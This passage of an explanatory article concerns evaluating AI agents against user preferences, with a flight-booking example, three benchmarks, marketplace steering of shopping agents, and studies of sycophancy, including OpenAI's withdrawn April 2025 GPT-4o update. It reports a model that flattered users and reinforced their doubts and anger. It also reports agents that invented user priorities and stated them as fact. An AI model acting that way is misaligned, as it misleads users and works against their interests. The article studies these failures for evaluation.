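| Always books A, the apparent optimum by specified reward | −160 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Disobeys at random, 27% of the time | −178 | 12 | 73% | 73% |
| Always obeys | −182 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Has learned that an hour is worth 30 euros, and always books B | −190 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

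The specified reward ranks these four agents in exactly the wrong order. The obedience rate alone would not help much either. The agent that disobeys at random and the one that always books B both follow 73% of orders, but the user loses 12 euros a trip with the first and nothing with the second.

An agent can also predict choices well and still serve the user badly. If the same user discounts future hours, counting an hour as only 10 euros when booking 60 days ahead, an agent that ignores the discounting will predict other advance bookings as well as any model could. But it will book A every time, at a loss of 30 euros a trip. Always obeying would lose only 22 on average, because the user still orders B 27% of the time. The tester can expose this error by holding out a whole kind of choice instead of a random sample. If the agent has never seen bookings made on the day of travel, it will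 expect the user to order B in 27% of them, when the real figure is 73%.

The user's later judgement can reveal things the other measurements leave out, such as how miserable a 5 a.m. departure was. But a user who wrongly believes flight A takes nine hours will stay pleased with flight B until somebody corrects them. The tester should therefore show users the real prices and durations of the alternatives before asking which flight they would have wanted.

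### Who decides what is best

An evaluator must decide what is best for the user before counting an order as mistaken or an action as the best available. Three recent benchmarks decide this in different ways. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices that a user's preferences have changed. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a household agent asks about preferences the user has not stated. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a shopping agent still finds the right product when the marketplace favors a different one.

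| Benchmark | What is best for the user | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | The reply that fits the user's current preference | A language model, which chose the preference when it generated the user's life |
| ADAPT | Satisfying as many of the user's relevant preferences as possible, all counted equally | The researchers, who wrote the preferences by hand |
| CAVEAT | The one product that meets every requirement and is best on every stated preference | The researchers, who designed each task so that only one product qualifies |

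### Preferences that have changed

In one HorizonBench example, a simulated user likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not her new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose from five replies, and one of the wrong ones suits her old preference.

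The benchmark's generator sets how each user changes before it produces six months of matching conversation, so the right answer is known. To find out how often preferences change, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The generator gives each life event a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences.

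Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models all got wrong without the history. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models did worse than random guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. This bias toward the outdated reply was small, but all 25 models showed it. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors must have another cause.

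Li and colleagues measured the failure to update more directly in a smaller experiment with 200 questions. They gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models answered 27.0% and 58.0% of the questions correctly, slightly less than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models had therefore failed to infer the change from the conversations they were given. Even with the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra missed about half the questions, so it had other problems too.

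Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% when it saw ten selected turns instead of the whole history. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. People who announce a new job don't usually mention how they like their questions answered. An agent that relies on notes about its user, like the one Liang and colleagues built, would probably keep the old note until the user complained.

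The survey of real people determined how often preferences change, but a language model supplied the direction, for example that a new chief executive would want direct frameworks instead of Socratic discussion. When three people saw the old preference and the life event for 60 questions, a majority agreed with the recorded answer on 52, and all three agreed with it on 42. A real executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, and a good assistant that noticed the promotion could ask her. The multiple-choice format doesn't allow this, so a high score shows only that a model can guess the likely change.

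### Preferences the user has not stated

ADAPT does let the agent ask the user questions. The agent makes breakfast in a simulated house for one of 16 users, each played by a language model. An instruction such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast" leaves out most of what the user wants. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal poured before the milk, and an average of 5.5 apply to each task. For every preference, Patel and colleagues wrote a short program that checks whether the agent satisfied it.

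They compared several agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. These are the results with users who played no part in training:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| May ask, but has no special training | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

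To train an agent to ask questions, Patel and colleagues compared its actions with those of a teacher model that knew the user's preferences. Where the actions differed, the agent proposed a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. The researchers added the question to the training data if it made that action sufficiently more likely. An agent that only learned to copy the teacher satisfied 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the agent that never asked. It may have learned to act as though it knew what the user wanted, since the teacher never needed to ask.

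The agent that knew all the preferences still failed to satisfy about a third of them, through mistakes such as toasting the bread and fetching the butter but forgetting to spread it. The trained agent's score of 42.9% is 57 points short of perfect, and it would probably still miss about 34 of those points if it knew everything about the user. A designer who saw only the 42.9% might try to improve the agent's questions when better planning would achieve more.

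The score also doesn't measure how much trouble the questions cause, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An increase from 34.3% to 42.9% amounts to about half a preference per breakfast, and the agent asks seven more questions to achieve it. Few people would welcome roughly 15 questions for each extra preference satisfied. Every preference also counts equally, so an agent that gives cow's milk to someone who avoids dairy can make up for it by satisfying their preference for having the cereal poured first.

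### A marketplace with its own interests

A website may steer an agent away from what the user wants, even when the agent knows what that is. Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces for their CAVEAT tasks, with listings ranging from groceries to holiday lodging. In a typical request, the user sets a requirement, such as a laptop under $1,000, and asks for the best on one or more features, such as the lightest. One product is always best on every feature the user mentions, so the agent never has to trade one feature against another. Choosing between flights A and B requires such a trade-off, so it could not be a CAVEAT task.

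Each task comes in two versions with the same request, products and prices. In one version, the marketplace uses eight common ways of steering customers, including sponsored listings, biased rankings, urgent messages and costs that appear only late in the purchase. It never states anything false. The other version, the *matched control*, has none of these. The measure is

loss from steering = share of best purchases without steering − share with steering.

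Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and in 17.3% of runs when they were steered towards another product. Their success without steering rules out the explanation that they were bad at shopping.

Li and colleagues then tested each kind of steering separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning effort (how much it thinks before acting) set to low. Without steering, the model always bought the best product on these 20 tasks. Sponsored listings alone reduced its success rate to 63.3%, biased rankings to 75.0% and delayed costs to 83.3%. Each of the other five kinds lowered the rate by 10 points or less, and all eight together reduced it to 51.7%. At high effort, the model reached 90.0% against all eight.

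However, more reasoning did not help in a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. The same model at high effort scored 90.0% there without steering and zero in 50 runs with it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. These runs repeat only five tasks, so they don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere.

Further experiments identified three weaknesses:

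- **Stopping too early.** When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 runs instead of 45, and bought it in 48 instead of none. Most agents had therefore seen the product before and rejected it, so its position must have changed how they judged it.
- **Inventing priorities.** A request named two features without ranking them. Among the products it had looked at, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named feature in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 after the researchers swapped the order. People do sometimes mention first what matters most to them, so the order is weak evidence. But the agents stated it as the user's priority, and they would have had nothing to trade off if they had kept looking.
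- **Deciding before the facts are clear.** When the full price appeared only on the product page, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs.

To fix these weaknesses, Li and colleagues made the agent write down the request in a fixed form before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking its search and its facts before buying. With both changes, the success rate in the large catalogue rose from zero to 80.0%. It was 6.7% with the written request alone and 66.7% with the checking tool alone, which suggests that the main fault was stopping too early. Putting the same advice into the agent's instructions raised the rate to only 13.3%.

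Applying all eight kinds of steering at once is a stress test, so the results do not estimate how agents do in real shops. The main score is also all or nothing. If a flight agent should have booked B for the 30-euro user, booking flight E (125 euros, four and a half hours) and booking the 20-hour coach would both count as failures, even though the user would lose 10 euros with E and 390 with the coach.

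### Why approval misleads

Most companies have no record of the right answer for their own users, so they rely heavily on whether people like the result. This rewards *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

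The usual tests had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over its testers'. It has since said it will add such tests and block a release over bad behaviour even if users like the model. OpenAI believes the ratings helped weaken another part of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. But the update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

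A flight agent could learn the same habit. Suppose the 30-euro user gives a thumbs-up to 90% of bookings that go through without comment, but to only 60% of those the agent questions first. An agent that never questions an order gets 90% approval and costs the user 8 euros a trip. An agent that questions every order for A gets about 82% approval and, if the user always answers correctly, costs the user nothing. Training on thumbs-up ratings therefore favours the agent that never questions an order.

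Several experiments have measured both how much people liked a sycophantic model and how it affected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People with the endorsing chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

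Nobody had established who was to blame in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In two further experiments, Cheng and colleagues used invented disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from being criticised.

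*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people that included a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it, but rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the measure was registered as exploratory. The study found no change in how much time people spent with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

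Users may not notice that sycophancy is harming them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students use two chatbots to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. When a student had a mistaken idea, one chatbot agreed with it and the other corrected it; otherwise they behaved alike. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

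Sycophancy doesn't always do measurable harm, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the version told to be objective was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the emails they wrote with its feedback were not significantly better, and they changed their opinions about as often whichever version they used. With about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a modest effect. People writing an email about the wrong headphones also have few chances to be badly mistaken, whereas beginners often are in the task Bo and colleagues chose.

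One could defend approval ratings by arguing that feeling understood has value and that adults who choose a sycophantic chatbot know what they want. That is reasonable for someone who wants comfort after a bad day, but much less convincing for the students, who wanted working programs and didn't realise that one chatbot was holding them back. A thumbs-up could mean that the user enjoyed the conversation or that they got a good result, so a designer should measure the two separately.

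### Finding the fault

Once the measurements show that something is wrong, the designer has to find the cause. The following steps begin with simulated users, because their utility is known:

1. **Run simple baselines on the same tasks.** One baseline always obeys, and another always takes the apparent optimum. If the agent can ask questions, add one that never asks and one that knows the user's utility from the start, as in ADAPT.
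2. **Start with a user who fits the model.** This simulated user makes choices exactly as the agent's user model assumes. If the agent still does badly after many choices, its assumptions are not to blame.
3. **Vary one influence at a time.** Change a workday to a holiday, the order of the words in the request or the position of a flight on the page, and keep everything else the same. Write down beforehand which changes should affect the booking.
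4. **Plant mistaken orders.** Include matching cases in which the user expresses no opinion. If the agent gives the right advice in those cases but agrees with the user's mistake, it is being sycophantic. If it gives bad advice in both, it doesn't know the answer.
5. **Plant orders based on private information.** The user has a good reason that the agent can't see, such as a colleague on the same flight.
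6. **Swap in a user who breaks the model's assumptions.** This could be someone who discounts the future, books out of habit or thanks the agent for everything. Begin with a slight departure from the model and increase it.

Steps 4 and 5 belong together because an agent can do well on one by failing the other. Suppose the 30-euro user orders flight A. Sometimes the order is a mistake, and flight B would be better by 30 euros. In the other cases, a colleague is on flight A, which makes A better by 70 euros. The agent sees the same order in both cases. The table gives the average loss in euros, not counting the user's effort in answering a question.

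| Agent | When the order is a slip | When there is a private reason | Overall, if 20% have a private reason | Overall, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 30 | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Always books B, the apparent optimum | 0 | 70 | 14 | 35 |
| Asks, and gets the right answer 90% of the time | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5 |

Always obeying is better than always booking B if more than 30% of these users have a private reason. A tester could therefore make either baseline look better by choosing the mix of cases. The report should give results for the two kinds of case separately, and any overall figure should use a mix that resembles real orders.

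Step 6 can show where a useful agent becomes harmful. In the earlier example, the user discounts future hours, but suppose the agent ignores discounting. If the user books less than 15 days ahead, the agent infers that an hour is worth more than 20 euros and correctly books B every time, so a test that used only bookings made a week ahead would measure no loss. Beyond 15 days, the inferred value falls below 20 euros and the agent always books A. Its loss jumps from zero to 30 euros a trip, while the loss from always obeying is only about 15 at that point.

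These are the faults that each result points to:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The agent does badly even when it knows the user's utility | Planning, or carrying out the plan |
| It does well when it knows the utility, but badly with a user who fits its model | Too little evidence, or an error in the inference |
| It does well with a user who fits its model, but worse than always obeying with another user | A misspecified user model |
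| It predicts choices well but the user loses utility | It has learned a consistent mistake as a preference |
| The booking changes with word order or position on the page | The agent has no fixed objective, or stops searching too early |
| The booking is the same on workdays and holidays | The model leaves out that influence |
| The agent adapts to a change only when the user states it | It doesn't work out what events imply about preferences |
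| It accepts mistaken orders without comment | It trusts orders too much, or its training rewarded agreement |
| It overrides orders that have a private reason | A missing feature, or too much confidence in its estimate |
| Users approve, but their results are worse than with a baseline | The agent has learned to please |

A result can have more than one cause, so the designer should fix one suspected fault at a time and repeat the test after each fix, as Li and colleagues did with the written request and the checking tool.

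Simulated users only make the mistakes that somebody thought of, so the agent also needs testing with real people. In a laboratory, the tester can pay participants according to the flight they get, for instance by deducting a set amount for each euro it costs and each hour it takes. This sets their utility for the task, while their misreadings and slips remain real. After release, the designer can give a random group of users an agent that carries out every order after stating the best alternative, and compare their later judgements with other users' judgements. The comparison should run for weeks, since people may take that long to notice that they are repeating the same correction or have stopped checking what the agent books.
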